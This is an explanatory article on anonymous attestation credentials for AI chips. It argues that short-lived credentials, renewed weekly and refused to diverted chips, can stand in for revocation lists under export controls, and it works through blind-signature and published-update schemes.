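# Expiring attestation credentials for AI chips: revocation by refusing renewal

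## What is an attestation credential, and why is an anonymous one hard to revoke?

An attestation credential is a signed permission that lets other people accept what a computer chip reports about itself. The chip's designer, a regulator or an accredited third party issues it, and whoever later relies on the chip checks it. For AI chips, these credentials could serve governments as well as customers. A country that exports AI chips under conditions might want to revoke the credential of a chip that has gone to a forbidden buyer. It could do this by making every credential expire soon and refusing to renew that chip's. This idea draws on research on anonymous credentials, phones and vehicles that already renew their credentials, and proposals for licensing chips. No published design appears to combine these for AI chips, so conclusions about AI chips are often inferences from those other systems.

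### How a chip attests

An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs it) or configuration, which the chip signs so that an outsider can check it. NVIDIA, which designs many of the graphics processing units (GPUs) used for AI, offers its customers attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

Suppose a hospital rents an NVIDIA H100 GPU from a cloud company and wants to check the chip before sending it patient records. The hospital's software sends the GPU a random number, called a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, called measurements, and signs the report with an attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this sequence for the H100's generation of chips. The hospital's software verifies the signature and confirms that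 the nonce is the one it sent, since otherwise the cloud company could replay a report from before someone tampered with the chip. It then compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, the report contains 64 measurement records, and any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

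The hospital still needs a reason to trust the key that signed the report. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret identity key fused into the hardware and a certificate from NVIDIA for that key. When the GPU starts, it derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and it signs a certificate for the attestation key with the identity key. The hospital's software can therefore follow a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The software uses its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.

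In this exchange the hospital is the verifier, meaning anyone who checks a chip's attestation and acts on the result. A separate body, the issuer, decides which chips' attestations should be accepted. The identity key is roughly like a traveller's fingerprint, because it identifies one chip for as long as the chip exists. The attestation credential is more like a visa. It is the issuer's permission, and the issuer can limit it to a validity period, attach conditions to it or refuse to grant another. NVIDIA's present scheme barely separates the two, because the certificate that makes a GPU's attestations acceptable also identifies the GPU.

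### Why an owner might want anonymity

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which specifies the contents of an attestation result, includes a field for a unique device identifier. Any scheme built on ordinary device certificates also identifies each device uniquely. The article *Enhanced Privacy ID* notes that this lets a verifier trace a device and everything that device has authenticated.

That is a matter of personal privacy for the owner of one laptop, but closer to a trade secret for a company with a data centre. A customer who rented capacity for a month could count the distinct certificates and learn the minimum size of the fleet. Matching certificates to network addresses could reveal which chips are at which sites, and two customers who compared their records could see which chips had moved from one of them to the other.

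These are inferences, and the evidence that owners of AI chips mind is indirect. In *Penrose*, McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at NVIDIA, designed a system for collecting performance data from GPUs in the field and made user anonymity a requirement. Each submission travels by a fresh route through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address, so the collecting server cannot link several submissions to one user. Ansari (2026), writing about governments in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says verification must supply enough evidence of compliance while protecting commercial and national-security secrets.

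The issuer and the verifier need not be the same party. An exporter acting as issuer could know exactly which chips it has approved, while a customer or foreign inspector who checks an attestation learns only that some approved chip produced it. This separation addresses the possible objection that anonymity works against an exporter's interest in knowing where its chips are.

### Proof without identification

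Chips should not all share the same secret key, even though that would be a crude way to make them anonymous. Once an attacker extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes (Camenisch, 2007, *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*).

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for security chips, first tried an intermediary called a Privacy CA (certification authority). The chip generates a new attestation key and authenticates it to the intermediary with its permanent key. If the permanent key is on the intermediary's list of valid chips, the intermediary certifies the new key. The verifier receives only the new key. The intermediary can easily revoke a chip by removing its permanent key from the list. But the intermediary has to take part in every transaction, and it can identify the chip for the verifier if the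 two share their records.

An anonymous credential removes that second weakness. The issuer checks that a chip is genuine, then signs a secret number that the chip holds, without learning the number. When a verifier later asks for proof, the chip gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds such a signature. This kind of proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The chip keeps the signature itself secret because a verifier could use it as a serial number.

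Schnorr's identification protocol, which Camenisch uses as a building block, lets someone prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it, using three messages. It works in a number system where computing y = gˣ is easy but recovering x from y is infeasible. The prover knows the secret x, and everyone knows y.

1. The prover picks a random r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
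3. The prover returns s = r − cx, and the verifier checks that gˢ · yᶜ equals t.

The check succeeds for an honest prover because gˢ · yᶜ = gʳ⁻ᶜˣ · gᶜˣ = gʳ. The random r masks x in the third message, so a verifier who follows the protocol learns nothing about x. A prover who does not know x has to guess the challenge in advance, and a guess at a k-bit challenge is correct with probability 1/2ᵏ.

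Schnorr's protocol on its own gives no anonymity, since y is public and belongs to one prover. Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen devised for security chips, extends the technique so that a chip can prove it knows a secret number f and the issuer's signature on f without revealing either. Each proof uses new randomness, so two proofs from one chip look no more alike than proofs from two chips. This property, called unlinkability, means that nobody can tell whether two attestations came from the same chip, or trace either of them back to when the issuer granted the credential.

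The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme for version 1.2 of its Trusted Platform Module, the security chip found in many computers. According to *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026), a variant called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is in billions of chips. The cryptography is thus mature, at least in the versions that do not have to resist quantum computers. The scheme's place in general attestation standards is less settled. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) is a draft specification that would fit the scheme into the internet's standard architecture for attestation, but it was last revised in March 2026 and has since expired.

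### Why a list of revoked serial numbers fails

Software can look up whether an ordinary certificate has been revoked. The hospital's software sends the serial number of each certificate in the GPU's chain to an NVIDIA service, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the sample exchange in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the response is valid for one day. If a certificate in the chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

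An anonymous proof contains no identifier for the verifier to look up. The issuer can publish the serial numbers of a thousand bad chips, but a verifier holding a valid proof from an unnamed chip cannot tell whether that chip is among them. Requiring the serial number would end anonymity for every honest chip too. Lueks, Alpár and colleagues therefore conclude in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers* that unlinkability rules out standard revocation by identity. Revocation lists can also grow long. The paper reports that the list for Belgium's electronic identity cards held more than 375,000 credentials, in a country of just over 10 million citizens.

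Cryptographers have built revocation lists that work without serial numbers, but they add work to every proof, including proofs from chips that nobody wants to revoke. In verifier-local revocation, each credential contains a random value r, and each proof includes a random h together with hʳ. The verifier raises h to every revoked value on its list and rejects the proof if any result matches, so its work grows with the list. A verifier that has kept old proofs can also use a published r to identify which ones the revoked chip made before its revocation. Cryptographic accumulators instead allow a compact proof that a credential still belongs to the permitted set, but an authority has to keep publishing updates to that set. EPID puts past signatures of revoked chips on the list, and every other chip must then prove that it produced none of them. Jeudy and Sanders report that in one recent design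 that resists quantum computers, a list of 1,000 entries leads to signatures of about 11.8 megabytes that take close to 90 seconds to generate. Their own scheme keeps the computationally demanding zero-knowledge part the same size however long the list grows, though the chip still sends one short element for each entry. For AI chips, 1,000 entries is not many, since 125 missing servers with eight GPUs each would fill such a list.

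### Three reasons to revoke a chip

How much any of this matters depends on why someone wants the chip revoked.

An attacker who extracts the secret from one chip can imitate that chip in any number of software copies, and under an anonymous scheme verifiers can't distinguish the copies from honest hardware. Direct anonymous attestation partially addresses this. Each proof includes a value N = ζᶠ, where f is the chip's secret and ζ is a base that the chip picks at random or derives from the verifier's name. If the stolen f becomes public, any verifier can compute ζᶠ and reject proofs that match. If the thief keeps f private, a verifier can suspect copying only if the same N appears too often. This check requires the base to stay fixed for a while, which makes the chip's visits to that verifier linkable. Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication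 and Attestation* explains that EPID also lets the manager of the revocation list revoke a device based on signatures it has made, though somebody still has to connect a suspicious signature with misuse. Key extraction is a greater danger for exported chips than for rented ones, because the suspect has physical possession of the hardware. Ansari judges that a substantial gap remains between today's commercial attestation and a system that could resist a state with physical access to the chip.

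**A vulnerable firmware version.** Thousands of chips may run the same vulnerable firmware. The verifier can refuse any report whose measurements match that version, without knowing which chip sent it. NVIDIA's attestation results already separate the chip from its software, with one status for the GPU's own certificates and others for the certificates behind the driver and firmware reference values. The owner can fix the problem by updating the firmware, after which the chip can be trusted like any other. An anonymous scheme can support this check if each proof discloses the firmware version, although disclosing a version that only a handful of chips run would narrow down which chip produced the proof.

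A **diverted chip** has moved to a place or a user that its export authorization does not allow. Its key may never have leaked, in which case verifiers have no stolen secret to compare against, and its firmware may pass every measurement. A revocation list could still catch the chip if someone had collected the information needed to revoke it in advance. Jeudy and Sanders note that the manager of an EPID group could collect this information when each chip registers, and Lueks and colleagues describe an escrow agent that stores the revocation values of all credentials. With EPID, every honest chip would still have to prove each time that it is not on the list. Lueks and colleagues concede that the escrow agent could use the stored values to link the activities of users who have not been revoked.

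Export controls make diversion a pressing reason to revoke, because they attach conditions to a chip that still apply after it is sold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari observes that the rules depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect its passage through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that traces illicit trade, has documented that restricted NVIDIA chips continue to reach China. A credential may therefore be proper when it is granted at the time of sale and become improper months later, when a reseller ships the server onward. The exporter who discovers this will probably have a serial number from an invoice or customs record, but an anonymous attestation does not reveal that number.

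## How does expiry take the place of revocation?

An exporter who knows only a chip's serial number can still act when the chip requests a new credential. The issuer has to identify which enrolled chip is making the request, so the serial number is enough to refuse it. If credentials last a week, every verifier will reject the chip within about a week, without anyone publishing a revocation notice. Adam Langley of Google gave the same rule for revoking web certificates, "just stop renewing it", on his blog, ImperialViolet (2011).

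McDaniel and Jamin (1998) call this implicit revocation in *Windowed Key Revocation in Public Key Infrastructures*. The issuer stops supplying the certificate and copies already in circulation expire, whereas under explicit revocation the issuer announces which certificates are bad and everyone checks the announcement. Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente describe the same approach for anonymous credentials in *Solving Revocation with Efficient Update of Anonymous Credentials*. The issuer makes each credential valid for one epoch, which might be a week, a few days or some hours, and reissues it to every holder still in good standing.

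### One chip from enrollment to rejection

Suppose that an issuer of credentials for AI chips uses epochs of seven days, ending at midnight on Sunday.

On Friday 8 January 2027, a data-centre operator in an approved country enrolls a new server. One of the server's chips uses its identity key to prove to the issuer that it is genuine. The issuer matches the chip to a serial number on the export authorization, records the owner and the approved site, and signs a credential for 11 to 17 January. The signature covers the expiry date, so the owner cannot change that date. Every chip's credential for that week has the same expiry date, because a unique date would make a chip easy to recognise.

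When a customer asks for an attestation during the week, the chip proves that it holds a credential from the issuer and discloses the credential's expiry date. The customer's software checks the proof, the nonce and the firmware measurements, then compares the expiry date with its own clock. This comparison replaces the revocation check, so the software doesn't have to download a list or query the issuer, and the chip doesn't have to prove that it is absent from a list. Camenisch and colleagues estimate that lists and accumulators typically at least double the work of proving and checking a credential, whereas expiry adds none.

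Each Sunday, the server requests a credential for the following week. The issuer looks up the enrollment, finds nothing wrong and grants the request, using methods described in the next section that keep the week's attestations untraceable. The owner only has to keep the server connected often enough to renew.

At noon on Friday 5 March, the operator sells the server to a forbidden buyer, who drives it across a border and has it running by the weekend. On Sunday 7 March, the server requests renewal as usual. The issuer has heard nothing about the sale, so it grants a credential for 8 to 14 March. At noon on Wednesday 10 March, a customs officer tells the exporter that the server has moved. The exporter informs the issuer, which marks the enrollment for refusal. Verifiers continue to accept the chip for the rest of the week.

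The issuer refuses the next renewal request on Sunday 14 March, and the credential expires at midnight. From Monday 15 March, every verifier that checks the date rejects the chip, without learning which chip it is or why its credential expired.

### How long a bad chip stays accepted

The exposure window is the time between the event that should end a chip's standing and the moment its last credential expires, including any grace period that verifiers allow. It has three parts:

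W = D + R + G

D is the delay in detecting the problem, R is the time left on the credential when the issuer finds out, and G is the grace period. In the example, D is five days (noon on Friday to noon on Wednesday), R is four and a half days and G is zero, so the window is nine and a half days. If verifiers accepted credentials for a day after expiry to allow for an issuer outage, the window would grow to ten and a half days.

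If bad news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, R averages half the validity period, or three and a half days for weekly credentials. Early renewal makes R longer because the news can arrive after a chip has already collected its next credential. If every chip collects its next credential a full day before the old one expires, R can reach eight days and averages four and a half. Early renewal and grace periods protect honest owners from outages, but they also give a diverted chip more time.

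McDaniel and Jamin use the term "window of vulnerability" for the longest time someone can keep using a revoked certificate. This window starts at revocation, so it excludes D, which is probably the largest part of the exposure for a smuggled server. If an exporter takes six months to discover a diversion, changing from weekly to daily credentials shortens the average exposure by only three days. Li and Feigenbaum similarly note in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* that a thief may have a stolen key long before anyone notices, and that no revocation scheme can fix this.

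The main limit of expiry is that it cannot revoke a chip immediately. The issuer in the example knew about the diversion on Wednesday but could not make verifiers reject the chip before Sunday midnight. Camenisch and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their scheme. Their scheme is also unsuited to very short epochs, such as an hour, because the issuer has to prepare an update for every holder. Correia, Santos and Rodrigues (2025) add in *LARA* that systems built on time slots need synchronized clocks, and that shorter slots leave less room for error. Their alternative returns to a list, which the authority can reissue as soon as it revokes someone. An issuer of chip credentials could also keep a list for emergencies, though this has drawbacks that a later section covers.

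However, revocation lists are often slower to take effect than they look. Huston (2026), in *Revocation*, examined a list that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt published in April 2026. Its replacement was not due for nine days, and a browser with a stored copy could miss a new revocation during that time. He also found that an answer from an online status service was valid for seven days. If lists change only once a week, he reasons, the issuer of a one-week certificate might as well let it expire instead of revoking it. Weekly credentials would still be slower than NVIDIA's one-day status answers, which are possible only for chips that identify themselves.

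### Exclusion becomes the default

A chip with an expiring credential stops being accepted unless somebody renews the credential, so nobody has to add the chip to a revocation list to exclude it.

The difference between expiry and revocation matters most when a request fails. Huston reports that many applications accept a certificate if their status query gets no answer, so an attacker on the network can block the query and have a revoked certificate accepted. Blocking a renewal request gains an attacker nothing, because the chip's credential then expires. Li and Feigenbaum explain that revocation lists have this weakness because a verifier needs complete and recent information about revocations to conclude that nobody has revoked a certificate, and in a large network even recent information is hard to distribute. With expiring credentials, the chip supplies the evidence itself by presenting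 a credential that hasn't expired.

Reversing the default can also catch chips that nobody has reported. If the forbidden buyer had shipped the server by sea, the server would have spent several weeks switched off in a container and arrived without a valid credential. The issuer could then require re-enrollment, in which the chip proves its identity again and the owner supplies new evidence of the chip's location. The credential would also expire on a stolen server, or on one whose owner has gone bankrupt and stopped maintaining it.

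Expiry can also affect honest owners, because a good chip's credential will expire if the issuer's service or the owner's network fails for long enough. Langley argued that if website certificates lasted a few days, nobody would care about a six-hour outage at the issuer, and only an outage lasting days would be a problem. The volume of requests should be manageable. According to Huston, Let's Encrypt's status service was answering about 140,000 queries a second at the start of 2025. If a million AI chips all renewed on Sundays, spread evenly over the day, they would send about twelve requests a second, though examining any evidence the issuer wanted would add to the work.

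The reversal is only partial if the issuer renews every enrolled chip that nobody has complained about. Such an issuer in effect still keeps a revocation list but no longer publishes it. The smuggled server obtained its credential on 7 March because it was online and requested one, and no one had objected. To exclude a diverted chip that stays online, the issuer has to demand evidence that the chip is still where it should be, and refuse renewal if it receives none.

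### The argument over revocation lists

The case for replacing revocation lists with recent credentials goes back to 1998, when Rivest considered in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* how Bob should decide whether to act on a signed message from Alice. Rivest argued that Bob should set the limit on how old Alice's evidence may be, because Bob suffers if he decides wrongly. An electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room, for example, might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly list cannot provide. Rivest also argued that Alice should fetch the evidence, since she can query the issuer as easily as Bob can and may be able to reuse the answer elsewhere. The simplest evidence is a newly issued certificate, which Alice can't get if her employer has just fired her.

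McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "Can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, first presented in 2000, separated the faults inherent in revocation lists from those that depended on the setting Rivest had assumed. They compared three settings and concluded that in some of them lists are the most efficient way to distribute revocations. They also disputed who bears the risk. In their example, which Li and Feigenbaum recount, a shopper sends a credit card number to a website. The shopper has limited liability for fraud, while the merchant risks its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum side mostly with Rivest. They think that whoever accepts a bad certificate, or their insurer, has the most to lose from any one fraud, and that only the person accepting it can enforce a standard when the certificate is accepted.

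Rivest's proposal that the holder should fetch the evidence also suits AI chips well. It saves the verifier a query and protects the customer's privacy because, as Huston points out, an online status check reveals to the issuer who is using which certificate and when.

The efficiency argument for revocation lists is weaker for chips. Li and Feigenbaum say that lists suit a small number of well-connected verifiers that each handle many requests, such as a company's internal web server. An inspector who checks thousands of chips fits that description, and if the chips gave serial numbers, McDaniel and Rubin would have a good case for lists. But anonymous attestations can shift the work of checking against a list onto the chips, however well equipped the inspector is.

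Who bears the risk depends on the threat. A hospital that sends patient records to a chip with a stolen key suffers the harm itself, so it has good reason to insist on recent evidence. A customer who rents cheap computing time on a smuggled server may lose nothing, because the harm falls on the exporting country, which is not a party to the transaction. Rivest's rule would let this customer set the age limit, even though the customer has no reason to make it strict and may know that the server is smuggled. The issuer therefore has to set the limit when the threat is diversion.

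Rivest's proposal for a more general guarantee could accommodate this. His certificate would carry three dates. It is definitely good from the first to the second, probably good until the third, and invalid after that. An issuer could fix the last date for everyone and let cautious verifiers insist on a credential that is still in its guaranteed phase. But this could make chips easier to identify. If one verifier demanded a credential less than a day old, a chip that renewed just to satisfy it would show a date that few other chips shared. To keep chips indistinguishable, the issuer would have to renew all of them on the strictest verifier's schedule.

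Rivest treated stolen keys separately. The owner of a stolen key would sign a "suicide note" declaring it invalid, and a bureau that collected these notes would certify that it had none for a given key. This part of his plan suits chips badly because it relies mainly on an owner who wants to report the theft, and in the export case the owner may be the person who extracted the key.

Web certificates have since moved slowly in Rivest's direction. Let's Encrypt now offers optional certificates that last 160 hours, and McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives the unreliability of revocation as a reason. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates last 90 days. Industry rules will cap lifetimes at 47 days from March 2029. Huston doubts that shorter lifetimes do much against attackers,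 who finish their work in minutes. He thinks 45 days is little better than 90 for that purpose, and seven days is probably little better than 45.

### Stolen keys, vulnerable firmware and diverted chips

Huston's objection applies fully to stolen keys. Software copies of a chip keep working until the credential expires, and a week is ample time to use them. After that, if the issuer knows which chip the attacker broke into, it can disable every copy with a single refusal to renew, even if the stolen secret never becomes public. But the copies' attestations are anonymous, so the issuer has to identify the chip some other way. Until it does, a single copy can renew on behalf of all the others.

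Verifiers hardly need expiry to deal with vulnerable firmware, because they can already reject the bad version by its measurements. Renewal is a useful backup. If the issuer renews only chips with the corrected firmware, unpatched chips lose their credentials within one renewal cycle, even if verifiers have not kept up with security notices. Verifiers should still check the measurements, since an owner could reinstall the old version after renewing.

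Expiry works best against **diversion**. The issuer needs only the chip's serial number to refuse renewal, and delay matters less than it does with a stolen key. A smuggled chip may be useful to its new owner for years, so one more week of accepted attestations is a small part of the use the exporter is trying to prevent.

Renewal also suits doubtful cases an exporter is likely to meet, such as a customs record that does not match an invoice. The issuer can decline one renewal while it investigates and resume the following week if the explanation is good. Li and Feigenbaum advise against putting ordinary certificates on hold in this way, because it is later hard to tell whether a certificate was valid on a given day. With weekly credentials, the issuer records a separate decision for each week.

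Refusing renewal affects a diverted chip only if someone requires an attestation from it, or if the chip needs a current credential to run. A buyer who wants the server for private use may never have to show a credential to anyone.

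## How can a chip renew without making its attestations traceable?

To refuse renewal to one chip, the issuer has to tell that chip apart from the others, which anonymous credentials are designed to prevent. Expiry makes this conflict easier to manage because a chip might attest thousands of times a week but renew only once. The issuer can therefore recognize the chip at renewal, as long as nothing it learns there helps anyone recognize the chip's attestations. Alternatively, the chip can stay anonymous even at renewal by proving that it is not on a list of refused chips.

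*Unlinkable Serial Transactions* (Stubblebine, Syverson and Goldschlag, 1999) describes a renewal scheme that cannot revoke one user at a time. It was designed for subscribers to online newspapers and encyclopedias who wanted to keep their searches private. A subscriber registers by name and receives a single-use certificate. At each visit, the subscriber spends that certificate and gets a new one, which the publisher signs without seeing it. The publisher cannot tell which certificates belong to which subscriber, so it cannot refuse to renew one person's. According to the paper, the only way to end one subscription early is to change the signing key and have everybody else start again, as if the key had been stolen. For AI chips, this would mean re-enrolling a million legitimate chips to exclude the eight in one smuggled server.

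The scheme excludes an unwanted subscriber when the signing key next expires, because everyone then has to register again by name. Only these identified renewals help with revocation, so how long an unwanted subscriber keeps access depends on the time between them.

### Identified renewal with a blind signature

In identified renewal, the chip identifies itself to the issuer but hides the value the issuer signs. This relies on the blind signature, which David Chaum introduced in 1983. In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by N. The issuer chooses d so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number.

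1. The chip proves its identity with its identity key. The issuer looks up the enrollment and stops here if it has marked the chip for refusal.
2. The chip picks a random number m, which will serve as its credential, and a random blinding factor b. It sends m · bᵉ.
3. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ · b.
4. The chip divides by b and keeps mᵈ, the issuer's signature on m.

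A verifier who later receives m and the signature mᵈ raises mᵈ to the power e and checks that the result is m. The issuer has seen neither number. For every possible m, exactly one b would have produced the same message in step 2, so the issuer could not work out which signature it made for which chip, even with unlimited computing power. Real systems sign a hash of m, because otherwise anyone could pick a signature first and then calculate the m that it signs.

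The issuer can't write an expiry date into m, because it doesn't see m. Kastner, Loss and Xu explain that a bank issuing digital cash has the same problem, so it needs a separate public key for each expiry date, and everyone who handles the coins has to keep an up-to-date list of keys. Weekly credentials for chips would need 52 keys a year, which seems manageable. A partially blind signature avoids the extra keys. Abe and Okamoto, in *Provably Secure Partially Blind Signatures*, show how the signer can include agreed information, such as an expiration date, without seeing the rest. With either method, the issuer has to use the same keys and dates for every chip. If it gave one chip its own key, it could recognize everything it had signed with that key. Stubblebine and colleagues therefore have the publisher post all its keys at regular intervals in one well-known place.

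A plain blind signature also acts as a serial number once the chip has shown it, because two verifiers who receive the same mᵈ know they have dealt with the same chip. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) avoids this by having the client send each token only once. The design is for anonymous authorization on the web, but it resembles chip renewal. An attester checks the client, perhaps by verifying a hardware attestation, and an issuer that trusts the attester signs a token. A website then accepts the token without learning who the client is. The design aims to prevent the website from matching a token to its issuance, even if the attester and the issuer both help. But because each token is sent only once, a chip that answered a thousand attestation requests a week would need to collect a thousand tokens at each renewal.

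The chip needs only one credential a week if it can prove that it holds the issuer's signature without showing it, as in direct anonymous attestation. *bpK#* (2026), a proposal for pseudonyms in national identity systems, outlines how to add expiry to such a credential. The issuer signs the user's public key together with a stable identifier and an epoch counter. The user later proves that they hold a signature for the current epoch without disclosing the identifier. The paper describes the change as straightforward and adding little overhead. For a chip, the identifier could be the serial number.

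In this version the issuer can know the whole signature, because the zero-knowledge proof hides it from verifiers. The issuer still should not learn the chip's secret number, since anyone who knows that number can impersonate the chip.

Because the issuer cannot see the secret, the owner of an approved chip could submit a smuggled chip's secret, and the issuer would unknowingly certify the smuggled chip. Camenisch and colleagues prevent this among human users by requiring each user to prove that the hidden secret matches their public key. An AI chip could generate the secret internally and sign the blinded request with its identity key, so outside software could not substitute another secret. This protection fails if the owner extracts the keys from an approved chip.

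Anonymous attestation has long been in use, but its designers have made mistakes. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found and fixed a privacy weakness in the original RSA-based scheme that a passive eavesdropper could exploit. In *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016) identified flaws in the security proofs of several later schemes. A scheme with a flawed proof may still be secure. But AI chips may stay in service for years, so it would be wise to put the renewal protocol in firmware that the manufacturer can update.

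### Published updates

Identified renewal requires every chip to exchange messages with the issuer every week. Camenisch and colleagues designed a scheme in 2010 to avoid such repeated exchanges for electronic identity cards, because issuing a card can involve a visit to a post office. The holder takes part only once, at enrollment. For each later epoch, the issuer calculates a small update for every credential in good standing and publishes it for the holder to download. The issuer can calculate these updates on a machine with no network connection, which helps protect the signing key.

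Applied to a chip, the scheme uses these quantities:

- h, h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are public elements of a group, a number system in which recovering an exponent is infeasible.
- x is the issuer's secret key, and y = hˣ is its public key.
- f is the chip's secret number, which the issuer never learns.
- b is a random number that the chip uses to hide f.
- id is the chip's enrollment number, and t is the number of the current epoch.
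- r and s are random numbers that the issuer picks afresh for each signature.

At enrollment the chip proves its identity and sends the issuer

P = h₀ᵇ · h₁ᶠ

P is a commitment. It ties the chip to one value of f but does not reveal it, since for any other f some choice of b would have given the same P. The chip also proves in zero knowledge that it knows b and f. The issuer stores P with the chip's record and computes the signature

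A = (h · P · h₀^r · ∏ hᵢ^mᵢ)^(1/(x+s))

The symbol ∏ stands for a product over the facts mᵢ that the issuer wants to certify. Here the facts are the enrollment number and the epoch, so the product is h₂^id · h₃^t. The issuer could certify more facts by adding h₄, h₅ and so on. The issuer sends A, r and s to the chip. Only someone who knows x can compute the exponent 1/(x+s), so the owner cannot make a signature for a later epoch.

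Checking the signature requires a pairing, a function ê of two group elements that satisfies ê(uᵃ, vᶜ) = ê(u, v)ᵃᶜ. Because y = hˣ, anyone can calculate h^s · y, which equals h^(x+s). The signature is valid if

ê(A, h^s · y) = ê(h · P · h₀^r · h₂^id · h₃^t, h)

since the exponent x+s on the left cancels the 1/(x+s) inside A. When the chip attests, it proves in zero knowledge that it knows values satisfying this equation, and it discloses only t.

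For the next epoch, t′, the issuer picks new random numbers r′ and s′ and returns to the stored P:

A′ = (h · P · h₀^r′ · h₂^id · h₃^t′)^(1/(x+s′))

It publishes (A′, r′, s′). The chip replaces A, r and s with these values, keeps its own b and f, and then has a credential for the new epoch.

**Refusal.** The issuer keeps a flag in each chip's record, changes it from 1 to 0 to revoke the chip, and skips records set to 0 when it calculates updates. In the example of the smuggled server, the issuer would set the flags for the server's chips to 0 on Wednesday 10 March and leave those chips out of the file it publishes that Sunday. The chips would still hold a genuine signature, but only for a week that had passed. Another chip's update would not work for them, because the issuer calculated it from a different P.

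A chip that has been switched off for ten weeks can skip nine updates and apply only the tenth, because the issuer calculates A′ from P and the new epoch number, not from the previous A.

**Work per attestation.** The epoch number adds one signed fact to a proof the chip has to make anyway. Some other methods of adding expiry take more work. Camenisch and colleagues mention one that suits almost any comparable signature scheme and puts the date in a second, ordinary signature. It roughly doubles the work for each proof, because the holder has to prove possession of both signatures.

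The issuer can publish A′ openly and the attestations remain anonymous. A stranger can download the update but cannot use it without b and f. A verifier who has downloaded every update still cannot match one to an attestation, because the chip never shows A′. For each attestation, the chip multiplies A′ by a random power of another public element, so the result is equally likely to be any element of the group. The file of updates does reveal how many chips the issuer has enrolled, and if an enrollment number disappears from one week to the next, anyone comparing the files can tell that the issuer has refused a chip. The issuer should therefore use random enrollment numbers, not serial numbers that a competitor could trace to a company.

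The amount of data is modest. Each update consists of one group element and two ordinary numbers. *Differential Trust* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairing curve for a related scheme, in which a compressed group element takes 48 bytes and an ordinary number takes 32. At the same sizes, an update here would take 48 + 32 + 32 = 112 bytes. A million chips would need 112 megabytes per epoch, or 120 megabytes with an eight-byte enrollment number on each entry. A year of weekly updates would total about 6 gigabytes.

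The issuer can also compute the updates quickly. With a shortcut that Camenisch and colleagues describe, each update takes two exponentiations. Li and colleagues measured about 0.11 milliseconds per exponentiation on a laptop-class processor, so a million updates would take under four minutes. Hourly epochs, which the scheme's designers ruled out, may therefore be practical for a million chips on current hardware.

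The issuer can also change any of the facts it certifies from one epoch to the next. Camenisch and colleagues give the example of a driver who loses the right to drive for speeding but can still use their licence as proof of age. A diverted chip is likewise still genuine hardware, so the issuer could keep certifying that it is authentic but stop certifying that it complies with its export authorization. Customers could then tell a smuggled chip from a counterfeit one, though the issuer might prefer not to serve a smuggler's customers at all.

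For an exporter, the main weakness of published updates is that the chip sends the issuer nothing, so the issuer doesn't learn whether the chip is switched on, what firmware it is running or where it is. Camenisch and colleagues count the ability to skip updates as an advantage, but it also removes a check that other forms of renewal provide. A smuggled server that had spent six weeks in a shipping container could download the latest file on arrival and attest again, and the issuer would never find out that it had been offline. Published updates can therefore revoke a chip that someone has reported, but they don't require the owner to supply evidence before the chip renews.

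### Updates from several issuers

Li and colleagues designed their 2026 scheme for credentials that depend on several issuers with unequal influence, such as the stakeholders in a blockchain project. A verifier accepts a credential if the issuers behind it have enough combined weight, and the weights can change each epoch. An exporting government, a chip designer and an accredited inspector might share authority over AI chips in a similar way.

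Each credential has a long-term part, which an issuer signs once, and a short-term part for the current epoch. The issuer has a new secret key z for every epoch. It calculates the short-term part by raising a number specific to the holder, called a tag, to a power that depends on z and the epoch. The holder multiplies the two parts together and randomizes the result before showing it. The short-term part is a single group element, so one issuer's updates for a million chips would occupy 48 megabytes.

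The scheme can probably exclude a single chip, although its main description does not offer revocation of individual holders. Its updates are meant to keep up with the changing weights, and the issuer calculates one for every registered user. But the issuer keeps a list of those users and calculates each update separately, using the user's tag, so it could leave one chip out. Verifiers would reject that chip in the next epoch because they accept only credentials with a current short-term part. The chip should not be able to make the missing part itself, because the security proof rests on a hardness assumption under which producing a short-term part that the issuer did not make counts as a forgery. This is an inference from the scheme's construction, and a designer would want a proof that covers this use explicitly.

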